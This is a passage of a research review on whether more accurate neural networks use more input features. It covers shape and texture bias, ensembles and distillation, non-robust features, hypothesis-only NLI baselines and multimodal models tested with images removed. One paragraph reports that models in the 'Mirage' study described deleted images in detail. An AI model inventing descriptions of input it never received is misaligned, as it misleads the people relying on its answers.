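1. Take 800 clean images from 16 categories. Divide each image into regions of three sizes and use wavelets, a standard mathematical tool, to measure how strongly patterns of different scales and directions appear in each region.
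2. Compress these measurements and find up to 15 combinations of them that best separate the 16 categories. This defines a space in which each image is a point.
3. In that space, divide the spread between the categories by the spread within them. Call the result $J_{\text{clean}}$. It is large when each category forms a tight group far from the others.
4. Suppress shape or texture in the same images, place the altered images in the same space, and calculate the ratio again. Call it $J_{\text{cond}}$.
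5. Calculate the share of the separation that has gone:

$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{cond}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for many strengths of each treatment, and compare a network's accuracy under the two treatments where their SDIs are similar.

If the ratio is 4 for the clean images and 3 after blurring, the SDI is 0.25. A fair test then compares that blur with a shape treatment that also has an SDI of 0.25, however strong the treatment looks to a person.

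Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which warps the image smoothly instead of cutting it into pieces. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion at similar SDIs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that, for these treatments, the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

### What each side has shown

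The calibration only partly explains the new result. Jiang and colleagues report one representative setting before any matching, and there blur already reduced accuracy more than distortion did in four of the five convolutional networks. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. The exception was EfficientNet, which kept 75% under blur and 73% under distortion.

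The change from shuffling to warping probably matters a great deal. By the low-level shape measures, the warping was about as destructive as 6×6 shuffling, yet the ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy. With shuffling, in the study by Burgert and colleagues, the basic ResNet-50 kept 28% and the modern one kept 62%. The comparison is rough because the networks and scoring rules differed. But warping could easily be less harmful because it leaves neighbouring parts of an object connected and adds no seams. Isolating the effect of calibration would require comparing patch shuffling and bilateral filtering at equal SDIs.

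The SDI also depends on the wavelet measurements. If they exaggerate the damage from warping, the method will pair a strong blur with a mild warp and make texture look more important than it is. Jiang and colleagues compressed each image to as many as 512 numbers, then fitted the space to the same 800 clean images they used as the baseline. With so many numbers for so few images, some of the separation in the clean images may be accidental, and almost any alteration could reduce it. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but fitting the space to one set of images and testing it on another would be more convincing. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the treatments, networks, images and measurements they used.

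The measures also differ in calibration. Burgert and colleagues measure how much accuracy a network loses under a particular treatment, while Jiang and colleagues measure the loss for a given amount of damage to the class information. If the shapes in a data set carry more of that information than the textures, removing shape could cause the larger total loss even if the network loses more accuracy per unit of texture information removed.

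The two results may both reflect reliance on small, connected details. Cutting an object into 36 pieces breaks up details such as an eye or the rim of a wheel. Gaussian blur also weakens them and is less selective than the bilateral filter, leaving 66% of the shape measure intact compared with the filter's 80%. Smooth warping bends these details but often leaves them recognisable. One group would describe the lost details as local shape and the other as texture. Neither study tests this possible explanation.

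Both groups find that colour matters least for ordinary photographs. Neither result contradicts the finding that networks often follow texture when it conflicts with shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) therefore treats cue-conflict and suppression tests as complementary. It describes its own networks' higher shape bias as a change in preference and does not claim a strict reduction in their reliance on texture.

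### Do more accurate networks use more of the three?

Geirhos and colleagues found mixed evidence for the claim in their paper's title that increasing shape bias improves accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary photographs, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was 60.2%, compared with 76.1%. A network trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones reached 76.7%, slightly above the network trained only on ordinary ones.

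Kim and colleagues tested that last network and found a shape bias of only 23%, almost the same as for ordinary training. Its small gain in accuracy therefore came with almost no change in how often it classified images by shape rather than texture. The table compares it with other networks they tested. BagNet-9 is a variant of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from squares of 9×9 pixels, so it can't use an object's overall shape.

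| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, repainted and ordinary images | 74.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| The same, then ordinary images only | 76.7% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 23% |
| ResNet-50, modern training with MixUp and CutMix | 80.3% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 19% |
| BagNet-9 | 46.4% | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
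| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29% |

The ResNet-50 with modern training is the strongest evidence for the idea that more accurate networks use more features. It is about four percentage points more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 and much better at recognising both shape and texture, though its shape bias is slightly lower. Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s with different training and found that the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

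Across designs, however, more accurate networks tend to be more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. Among the 14 convolutional networks with ordinary training, the correlation with accuracy is 0.91 for shape sensitivity and −0.54 for texture sensitivity, calculated from the paper's figures. ResNet-152, for example, is far more accurate than BagNet-9 and much better with shape, but worse with texture. Designs that combine evidence from larger areas of the image tend to recognise shapes better and textures less well, so accuracy can rise even as a network gets worse at using one of the cues.

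These sensitivities show what a network can recognise from one cue alone, not how much it depends on that cue in an ordinary photograph. Kim and colleagues didn't measure colour.

Burgert and colleagues tested all three attributes, but their scores don't measure how many a network uses. The ResNet-50 with modern training is more accurate than the basic one and loses less accuracy under every kind of suppression. It may be able to fall back on texture when shape is missing, which would mean it uses more attributes. Or it may still be using shape, for example by recognising an ear within a single shuffled piece of the image. Training with CutMix may also have prepared it for shuffled pieces.

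Higher accuracy doesn't always bring this resilience either. EfficientNet is roughly ten points more accurate on ImageNet than the basic ResNet-50, but its relative accuracy without local shape is slightly lower (0.24 compared with 0.28). The test may have disadvantaged EfficientNet, because the test images were about half as wide as its training images. Swin has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as EfficientNet, but its relative accuracy without local shape is 0.71.

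Testing networks of different accuracy on images with two attributes removed at a time would help to distinguish networks that can use several attributes from those that rely mainly on one and can still use the traces of it that remain. Burgert and colleagues ran this test only on ResNet-50s with the same initial training, so their results can't show whether more accurate networks can use more attributes.

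## When do better generalisation and wider feature use go together?

Using more features should raise accuracy when some test images lack the features a network already uses. In the cats and trucks example, model B gains only on cats whose ears are folded or hidden. The best-known evidence that this happens in real image collections comes from ensembles. Averaging the outputs of several networks trained on the same images is usually more accurate than using any one of them, perhaps because each network has learned only some of the features that identify a class.

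### The multi-view model

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) turned this explanation into a mathematical theory. We can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, features that Allen-Zhu and Li call views. Most photographs of cars show all three, but one taken from the front may hide the wheels.

Their simplest example has two classes and four features. Features $v_1$ and $v_2$ identify the first class, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ identify the second. Both features of the correct class are present in 80% of examples, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Every example also contains one feature from the wrong class at a tenth of the normal strength, as when a car's headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

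A single network quickly learns one feature per class, and its random starting weights determine which. Suppose it learns $v_1$ and $v_3$. It can then classify all the examples with two features and half of those with one, which is 90% of the total. These examples now have almost no influence on training, as with simplicity bias. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn a new feature from them, so it memorises them by their noise. It reaches 100% training accuracy and about 90% test accuracy.

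Another network may learn $v_2$ instead of $v_1$ and be just as accurate. The chance that ten networks all learn the same feature for a given class is $2\times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.2%, so an ensemble that averages them almost always responds to both. The ensemble classifies nearly everything correctly because it uses more features.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer networks and many classes. If a share $\mu$ of the examples contain only one view, a single network has an error of about $0.5\mu$, while a large enough ensemble has an error of at most $0.01\mu$.

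They also prove that one network of the original size can match the ensemble through knowledge distillation (training it to reproduce the ensemble's scores instead of the labels). If a first-class example contains a faint trace of $v_4$, the ensemble gives the second class a small score, but a network that has learned only $v_3$ does not. The new network therefore has to learn $v_4$ as well to reproduce that score.

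Training a new network to copy a single earlier one also helps. The new network learns one feature from its own starting point and another from the earlier network. The two features differ about half of the time, so the error falls to roughly $0.25\mu$.

The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for three sizes of ResNet. "Trained jointly" means that ten networks were trained as one large network whose output is the sum of their outputs.

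| Network | Single | Ten averaged | Ten trained jointly | Distilled from the ten | Distilled from one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.0% | 81.5% | 73.0% | 79.2% | 79.1% |

The jointly trained networks have as many parameters as the ensemble but do worse than a single network, so size alone can't explain the ensemble's advantage. A distilled network keeps 40% to 56% of that advantage, less than the theory predicts. Averaging ten distilled ResNet-28-2s adds only 1.4 points, while averaging ten ordinary ones adds 4.7, which fits the idea that distilled networks already share most of their features.

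Averaging the networks' outputs could also improve accuracy by cancelling random errors, without adding any features. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt this, partly because the single networks differ in accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point, but equally accurate networks can still make random errors on different images. Their experiments with artificial data are better evidence. When the inputs were random numbers from a normal distribution, with no separate views to find, averaging made the outputs less variable but did not improve accuracy.

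### Counting features across twenty networks

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, checked whether real networks and images fit the multi-view model. They trained 20 ResNet-18s on random selections of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and then counted features as follows:

1. In each network, find the main directions along which the last layer's activity varies, and treat each direction as a feature.
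2. Treat directions in different networks as the same feature if their values are strongly correlated across the test images.
3. Say that an image contains a feature if its value along that direction exceeds a threshold.

In the count, images the networks disagreed on tended to contain more features, many of them rare, than images most networks got right. This is the opposite of the multi-view model, in which every network correctly classifies the images with more features and the networks disagree about those with fewer. The images with the fewest features looked alike, and those with the most showed unusual objects or viewpoints.

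Other results fit the multi-view model better. The networks learned different features, and networks that shared many features tended to make the same mistakes. The more images a feature appeared in, the more networks learned it.

This count is strong evidence against the model's account of which images are easy, but weaker evidence against the broader idea that ensembles cover more features, because a direction in the last layer may not correspond to a feature like a headlight. A strange photograph might produce some activity in many directions because it fits no class well. Carter and colleagues counted pixels instead and found larger sufficient subsets for correct answers than for confident mistakes, so the result depends on what we count.

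Jiang, Baek and Kolter propose a replacement with two kinds of image. A share $p_d$ contain a few common features, and the remaining $p_r$ contain a larger number of rare ones. Suppose a class has $t_d$ common features, of which an image shows $n_d$ and a network has learned $c_d$, with $t_r$, $n_r$ and $c_r$ defined likewise for rare features. The network is right if it has learned any feature in the image, and otherwise it guesses between two classes. Its expected accuracy is

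$$p_d\left[1-\frac12\frac{\binom{t_d-c_d}{n_d}}{\binom{t_d}{n_d}}\right]+p_r\left[1-\frac12\frac{\binom{t_r-c_r}{n_r}}{\binom{t_r}{n_r}}\right].$$

Each ratio of binomial coefficients is the chance that an image shows none of the features the network has learned. Suppose 70% of images show 5 of 20 common features and the rest show 10 of 180 rare ones. A network that has learned 7 common and 3 rare features per class then has an accuracy of 84.5%. A network that has learned twice as many of each has an accuracy of 89.4%.

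In this model, a more accurate network must have learned more features, or at least a different mix of them, because the model assumes that one learned feature is always enough to give the right answer and that no feature ever points to a wrong one. The assumption didn't hold for the voter that added two coin flips to three good features. The coin flips could point to the wrong answer, and the voter's accuracy fell.

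### Training methods that help neglected features

If networks miss useful features because easy ones dominate training, a method that holds back the easy ones should improve both feature learning and accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) seems to do this, although it was designed to find weights that small changes would not harm. Ordinary training updates the weights using the gradient of the loss at their current values. SAM first takes a small step that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

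In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue that the uphill step also balances the features. The quickest way to raise the loss is to weaken the last layer's weight on the feature that contributes most to correct answers, which is usually the easy one. Weakening that weight has two effects on the update.

First, examples that the easy feature already handles regain some influence on the weights. An example with a score of 4 in favour of the correct class has an influence of $1/(1+e^4)\approx 0.018$. If the uphill step halves the score to 2, the influence rises to about 0.119, more than six times as much. Second, the update to each feature is proportional to its weight in the last layer, so the hard feature receives a larger share. Springer and colleagues applied each effect separately to an artificial task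 with an easy straight-line feature and a hard spiral one. Each improved the learning of the spiral, and together they matched a simplified form of SAM.

They then compared SAM with ordinary training on four image datasets, each with two labelled features. They measured how well a linear classifier could recover each feature from a network's internal activity, using data in which the two features were unrelated. The table gives error rates for ordinary training first, then SAM.

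| Data | Test error | Error on the easier feature | Error on the harder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 4.7% → 4.3% | 10.9% → 8.7% | 20.9% → 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 5.2% → 4.6% | 11.7% → 7.8% | 21.8% → 19.7% |
| Digits with photographs | 0.1% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 12.7% → 10.2% |
| Digits with clothing | 0.5% → 0.0% | 5.8% → 0.3% | 11.6% → 10.5% |

Accuracy and feature quality improved together on all four datasets, although the changes for the harder feature on Waterbirds and the clothing images were about as large as the variation between runs. But accuracy is very insensitive to the improvement in feature quality. On the faces, the error for the harder feature fell by 5.8 points, while the test error fell by only 0.4. On the spiral task, both methods predicted every label correctly, so accuracy did not distinguish them.

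These measurements also concern what a network represents. On the spiral task, SAM hardly changed the relative weights that the last layer gave to the two features, so a network that represents the spiral better need not rely on it much more for its answer.

Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, offer more direct support for a link between wider feature use and accuracy. They grouped the training examples by the network's output early in training, picked out a cluster with similar outputs, and trained the network with extra copies of the rest. This raised ordinary test accuracy with and without SAM. Combined with existing methods, it gave the best results then known for several networks, including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

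Reducing simplicity bias can raise accuracy, but many other changes to training also raise it. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that simplicity bias has fallen.

### Ten small networks and one large one

Features that add little on the ordinary test set may still help when the task or data changes. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022) joins the internal features of several networks that differ only in their random starting points. The joined features carried little extra information about the original task on data from the same source, but much more when the task or the data changed. The paper's explanation is that training does not favour collecting features that don't improve performance on the training data.

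Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, builds on this work and tries to make networks learn what they would otherwise neglect. Yunis first tried this on the stacked digits and photographs of Shah and colleagues. After training a small network, Yunis found the three strongest directions in each of its weight matrices except the last. Yunis then trained a new network on the same images while preventing it from using those directions, and repeated the process for up to 50 rounds.

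In the early rounds, swapping the digits for those of the other class led to an error rate of almost 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs led to an error rate above 60%, so the networks had come to depend on them. Training accuracy stayed close to perfect, but accuracy on new images fell because the photographs were harder to learn from. The later networks also depended much less on the digits. As when Marcu mixed the digits, one dominant feature replaced another.

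Yunis then trained ResNet-18s on small versions of ImageNet photographs from ten classes and froze them. A linear classifier sorted CIFAR-100 images using only the frozen networks' features. The wide network below is four times as wide as the others and has about 181 million parameters, compared with 11 million for each small network.

| Source of the features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One wide network | 25.1% |
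| Ten small networks, ordinary training | 29.8% |
| Ten small networks, earlier directions blocked | 30.4% |
| Ten small networks, penalty for similarity | 35.7% |

The ten small networks beat the wide one despite having fewer parameters in total. Part of their advantage may come from giving the linear classifier more numbers to work with, but that can't explain the difference between the sets of ten. Blocking directions hardly helped, probably because the networks found the same features again in a different arrangement. The penalty in the last row raised accuracy by almost six points. It compares how two networks group the same images, so rearranging the features doesn't avoid it.

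In earlier work that Yunis describes, a large network and an ensemble of small ones with the same total number of parameters performed about equally well on data like their training data. Someone who compared only their ordinary test scores would therefore miss the additional features.

The split was even clearer in Yunis's language models. Six small models did slightly worse than one model three times as wide on stories like those in training, but better on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. But here the penalty for similarity didn't help, and neither did several ways of making the models' predictions differ. The models seemed to lower the penalty by rearranging their internal activity without changing their predictions.

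### When extra features make a model fragile

Some features raise accuracy but fail under small changes to the input. Tsipras and colleagues give an example in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1. One feature, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time. Another $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

Suppose $d=100$ and $\eta=0.3$. One weak feature has the correct sign only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has a mean of $0.3y$ and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time. A model that uses the average is more accurate than one that uses $x_1$, and it uses 100 features instead of one.

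Now suppose an adversary can shift every feature by up to 0.6. Shifting all the weak features towards the wrong class changes their mean to $-0.3y$, so their average gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of $x_1$, so the narrower model keeps its 95% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no model can avoid this trade-off. If $x_1$ is right with probability $p$ and a model's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy against an adversary who can shift each feature by $2\eta$ is at most

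$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$, a model that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. Similarly, on handwritten digits, a model's ordinary accuracy rose and its robustness fell as it was allowed to use more of the features that were only weakly related to the label.

Non-robust features predict the label, but tiny alterations to the input can make them indicate a different one. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, looked for such features in five collections of medical images. They altered each training image very slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a specialist, these images would look unchanged but mislabelled. Only the small patterns added by the alterations consistently predicted the new labels.

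A new network trained on these images scored 59% on unaltered tissue slides (guessing would give 11%) and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (guessing would give 50%). Each score is the average of the accuracies for each class, so common classes don't dominate. Both scores are well above chance, so the non-robust patterns were useful on ordinary test images.

Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training to discourage reliance on such patterns. The table shows two of the collections. The damaged images have noise, blur, altered contrast and similar changes.

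| Images | Training | Ordinary test images | Damaged test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Ordinary training gave higher accuracy than adversarial training on undamaged test images in all five collections, but adversarial training gave higher accuracy on damaged images in every collection except the pneumonia X-rays. This fits the view that ordinary networks gain accuracy from additional, fragile features. However, adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, so other effects may explain part of the difference. Mouton and colleagues also used only 32×32-pixel images and a single network design.

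If we count fragile patterns as features, these results partly support inferring wider feature use from higher test accuracy, because the more accurate networks probably use more features. But the additional features may not help when part of the input changes.

### Removing a feature that adds no information

People often call a feature spurious if it predicts the label in the data but shouldn't influence the answer, such as the background of a photograph. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the other features determine the label completely.

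An article for the Stanford AI Lab explains the result using a model that predicts a number. The correct answer is $2z_1+2z_2+2z_3$, and the spurious feature is $s=z_1+2z_2-2z_3$, so $s$ adds no information to the other three. The only training example has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=z_3=0$, so the answer is 2 and $s=1$. Many sets of weights fit this example. Suppose training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as researchers believe gradient descent tends to do.

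Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and ignores the rest. With $s$, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, because that lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Substituting the formula for $s$ shows that this second model really computes $2z_1+2z_2-2z_3$. It is exactly right about $z_2$, which it never saw vary, and badly wrong about $z_3$. Removing $s$ therefore increases the error on test data in which $z_2$ varies and reduces it where $z_3$ varies. (The article states these two cases the other way round, but its own weights lead to this result.)

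Khani and Liang found similar effects in a small network that predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. The network also received an input indicating whether the person wore earrings, which was correlated with wearing lipstick. Removing that input lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point, from around 82%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings or neither, and rose for people who wore only one of them.

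The more accurate network used one more feature, as the usual inference would suggest. But the one-point gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much the network relied on that feature, because reversing the earrings input lowered accuracy by about 17 points.

Models with equal accuracy can also differ in their feature use. Khani and Liang show that a procedure using additional unlabelled data can remove a model's reliance on a spurious feature without lowering overall accuracy.

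### Why measuring feature learning does not settle the matter

Perhaps we could check whether accuracy rises with how much a network has learned internally. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) argue that existing measures capture the strength of feature learning, meaning how far training changes a network's internal features, but not the quality of those features. They define quality as the reduction in test error compared with a predictor that keeps the network's initial features fixed.

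One study compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Only networks trained on correct labels can learn anything that helps on new data, so a good measure of quality should distinguish the two. On CIFAR-10, neither the distance between the initial and final features nor the number of last-layer features needed to account for 95% of the output did so. The second measure seems close to a count of the features in use. In an artificial task, the distance measure did separate the two kinds of network, but rescaling their outputs removed the difference and barely affected the test error.

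Another candidate is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a network's internal activity. Marcu includes it in a survey of quantities that might capture generalisation. Intrinsic dimension can't replace a count of features, because a network can use several features through a single dimension, as the majority vote of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ does. A network could also store ten unrelated coin tosses that don't affect its answer, which would add ten dimensions without changing which features it uses.

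### When a gain in accuracy is fair evidence

We rarely know the highest accuracy a model can reach with a given set of features, so a gain in accuracy is usually evidence, rather than proof, that the model uses more features. The strength of that evidence depends on where the gain occurs.

Additional features add little to test accuracy unless some test examples lack the features that the less accurate model uses, or those features are misleading on some examples. In the multi-view example, a single network gets all the examples with two features right and about half of those with one. The one-feature examples make up a fifth of the data, and the ensemble's ten-point gain comes entirely from them. If the gain had been spread evenly over both groups, better use of the same features would be a more likely explanation.

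Real data sometimes allow a similar check. The final pneumothorax detector of Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues improved over the intermediate version more on X-rays without tubes than on X-rays with them, which suggests that it made more use of the lung. But it also came to depend less on the tube, so the result doesn't show that it used more features overall.

The two models should also be as alike as possible in design, training data and size, and the gain should be larger than the variation between training runs. Even then, the more accurate model may have learned to use the same features more reliably. Randomising the feature that supposedly accounts for the gain can show whether this is the case. Model C, for example, lost its lead over Model A when a coin toss replaced $x_2$, so that lead depended on a feature that A didn't use.

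## Do language and multimodal models show the same gap?

Language models and multimodal (image-and-text) models can also reach high accuracy without using everything in the input. Many of their tasks come in parts, such as a question and a picture, so researchers can remove one part and check whether accuracy stays high. If the task is supposed to require that part, a high score without it shows that something else in the data can predict the answer, but not that a model given the whole input uses the same shortcut.

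### Guessing from half of the problem

The test became well known in natural language inference, where a model is given a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and has to decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67.0% of test examples in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, where always giving the most common answer would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it scored 52% to 54%, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

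In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) also tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. On six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%, the model did better than always guessing the most common answer. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

The clues in SNLI come from how people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to quickly write one sentence for each label. For contradictions they often used words like "nobody" or "sleeping", and for entailments they used general words like "animal" and "outdoors". "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises described photos of dogs.

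Gururangan and colleagues concluded that models trained on both sentences also rely heavily on these clues. They called a test example easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it didn't. The best of three models trained on both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap fits their conclusion, but the hard examples may also be harder for a model that reads both sentences properly. And a model that used only the classifier's clues would not get 72.7% of the hard examples right.

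### When a partial-input model fails

A low score for a partial-input model doesn't prove that the data are free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this with altered versions of SNLI. In the first, they made three copies of each example, one per label, and replaced the premise with the label's name. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different labels and can only guess, while a model that sees both sentences can read the label from the premise.

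A premise-only model would expose that trick, so they built a second version that neither half gives away. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination determined the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
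| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so one code word alone gives no information about the label, like a single bit in the parity problem. A model given both sentences can score 100% by looking up the pair of code words, without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only version of BERT, a widely used language model, scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, correctly labelling 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For instance, the word "camera" helped it label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, because children in front of cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

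A small gap between a full model and a partial one is also hard to interpret. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples designed to fool existing models. In the second round of examples, a network trained on both sentences scored 43.3%, and a hypothesis-only version scored 42.6%. The same two networks scored about 86% and 52% on MultiNLI, so the full network probably could use premises. The gap was probably small because the adversarial examples were too difficult for the full network, rather than because it ignored the premise.

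### Testing the model instead of the data

A hypothesis-only model is a separate model, so its score is evidence about the data. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested the full models in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced the premise with one from another example, much as in randomised accuracy. Deleting the premise would have given a full model an unfamiliar kind of input, which causes the same problem as removal artefacts in images.

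Two unrelated sentences should almost always be neutral. Elazar and colleagues therefore took the examples that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction, swapped the premises, and measured how often the label changed, which they call the model's attentiveness. They checked 50 swapped pairs by hand in each dataset and left out SNLI, where only 70% of the swapped pairs were neutral.

On MultiNLI, the attentiveness of 12 fine-tuned models ranged from 47% to 82%, so they often kept an answer after the premise was replaced with one that no longer supported it. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the same models were at least 97% attentive, even though models trained on only part of the input also did well. The presence of a shortcut in the data therefore did not reliably show that models trained on the full input used it.

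Accuracy was also a poor predictor of attentiveness. T5-large, one of the 12 models, scored 89.3% on MultiNLI with an attentiveness of 71.5%. After training that included swapped pairs labelled as neutral, its accuracy was still 89.3%, but its attentiveness was 99.7%. GPT-3 learned the task from worked examples in its prompt. As the number of examples rose from none to nine, its accuracy improved but its attentiveness fell from 93% to 62%.

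A model can be highly attentive without understanding the premise. Elazar and colleagues note that it could pass by checking whether the two sentences share any words. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used a more demanding test. They took examples that a simple model had got right, usually from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. A full model was right on 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI examples for five of the six possible label changes, but on only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The model had learned to use the premise, though the clues the simple model relied on may sometimes have outweighed it.

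*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI judges that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's work. It moves a cue within the record but leaves the error in place, so only the cue can explain a change in the judge's answer.

### Taking the image away

Researchers have run similar tests on multimodal models by deleting the images from questions about them. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested leading 2025 models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Guessing would get 20% of these right. The table gives accuracy with the image, then without it.

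| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% → 66.5% | 80.5% → 78.4% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

Models with equal accuracy again behaved differently. On JAMA, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally accurate with images, but without them o3 lost two points and Gemini lost ten. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images, far below chance, because it often refused to answer, which was arguably the right response. Its large loss is therefore weak evidence of how much it relied on the image.

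A model that uses the image may still show only a small loss if the text can substitute for it, as with the majority voter's features.

The accuracy lost by removing the image also depends on the wrong options. Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options in the 175 questions with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, so it had been using clues in the original options. Its accuracy with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the new options were easy to rule out. Removing the image thus lowered accuracy by 29 points with the original options and 71 points with the irrelevant ones, although the model, the questions and the images were the same.

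Replacing the image avoids some of these problems. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues substituted an image that made one of the wrong options correct, and GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see this drop as evidence that the model relies on brittle associations, but the scores also show that it uses the image. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer both times and be correct for at most one of the two images, so its two scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have changed from one correct answer to another on at least about 35% of the questions.

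By the same calculation, the minimum is 29% for o3, 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9% for o4-mini. GPT-4o's scores add up to only 78%, which gives no minimum. The most accurate model on the original images has the highest minimum, which somewhat supports the idea that better models use more of the input. But with only 40 questions, the order could easily change.

### The best model with images is the worst without them

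*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) deleted the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. The models often described the missing images in detail. On average, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. This ratio isn't corrected for guessing, so a model that scored 60% with images and guessed among five options without them would still keep a third of its accuracy.

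Asadi and colleagues report the number of correct answers without images for three of the models on three benchmarks. The table gives accuracy with images first, then accuracy without them, which is calculated from those counts. MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, and MicroVQA covers microscopy.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 44.6% | 77.8% → 37.9% | 68.8% → 32.1% |
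| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 47.9% | 65.5% → 43.9% | 61.5% → 43.8% |
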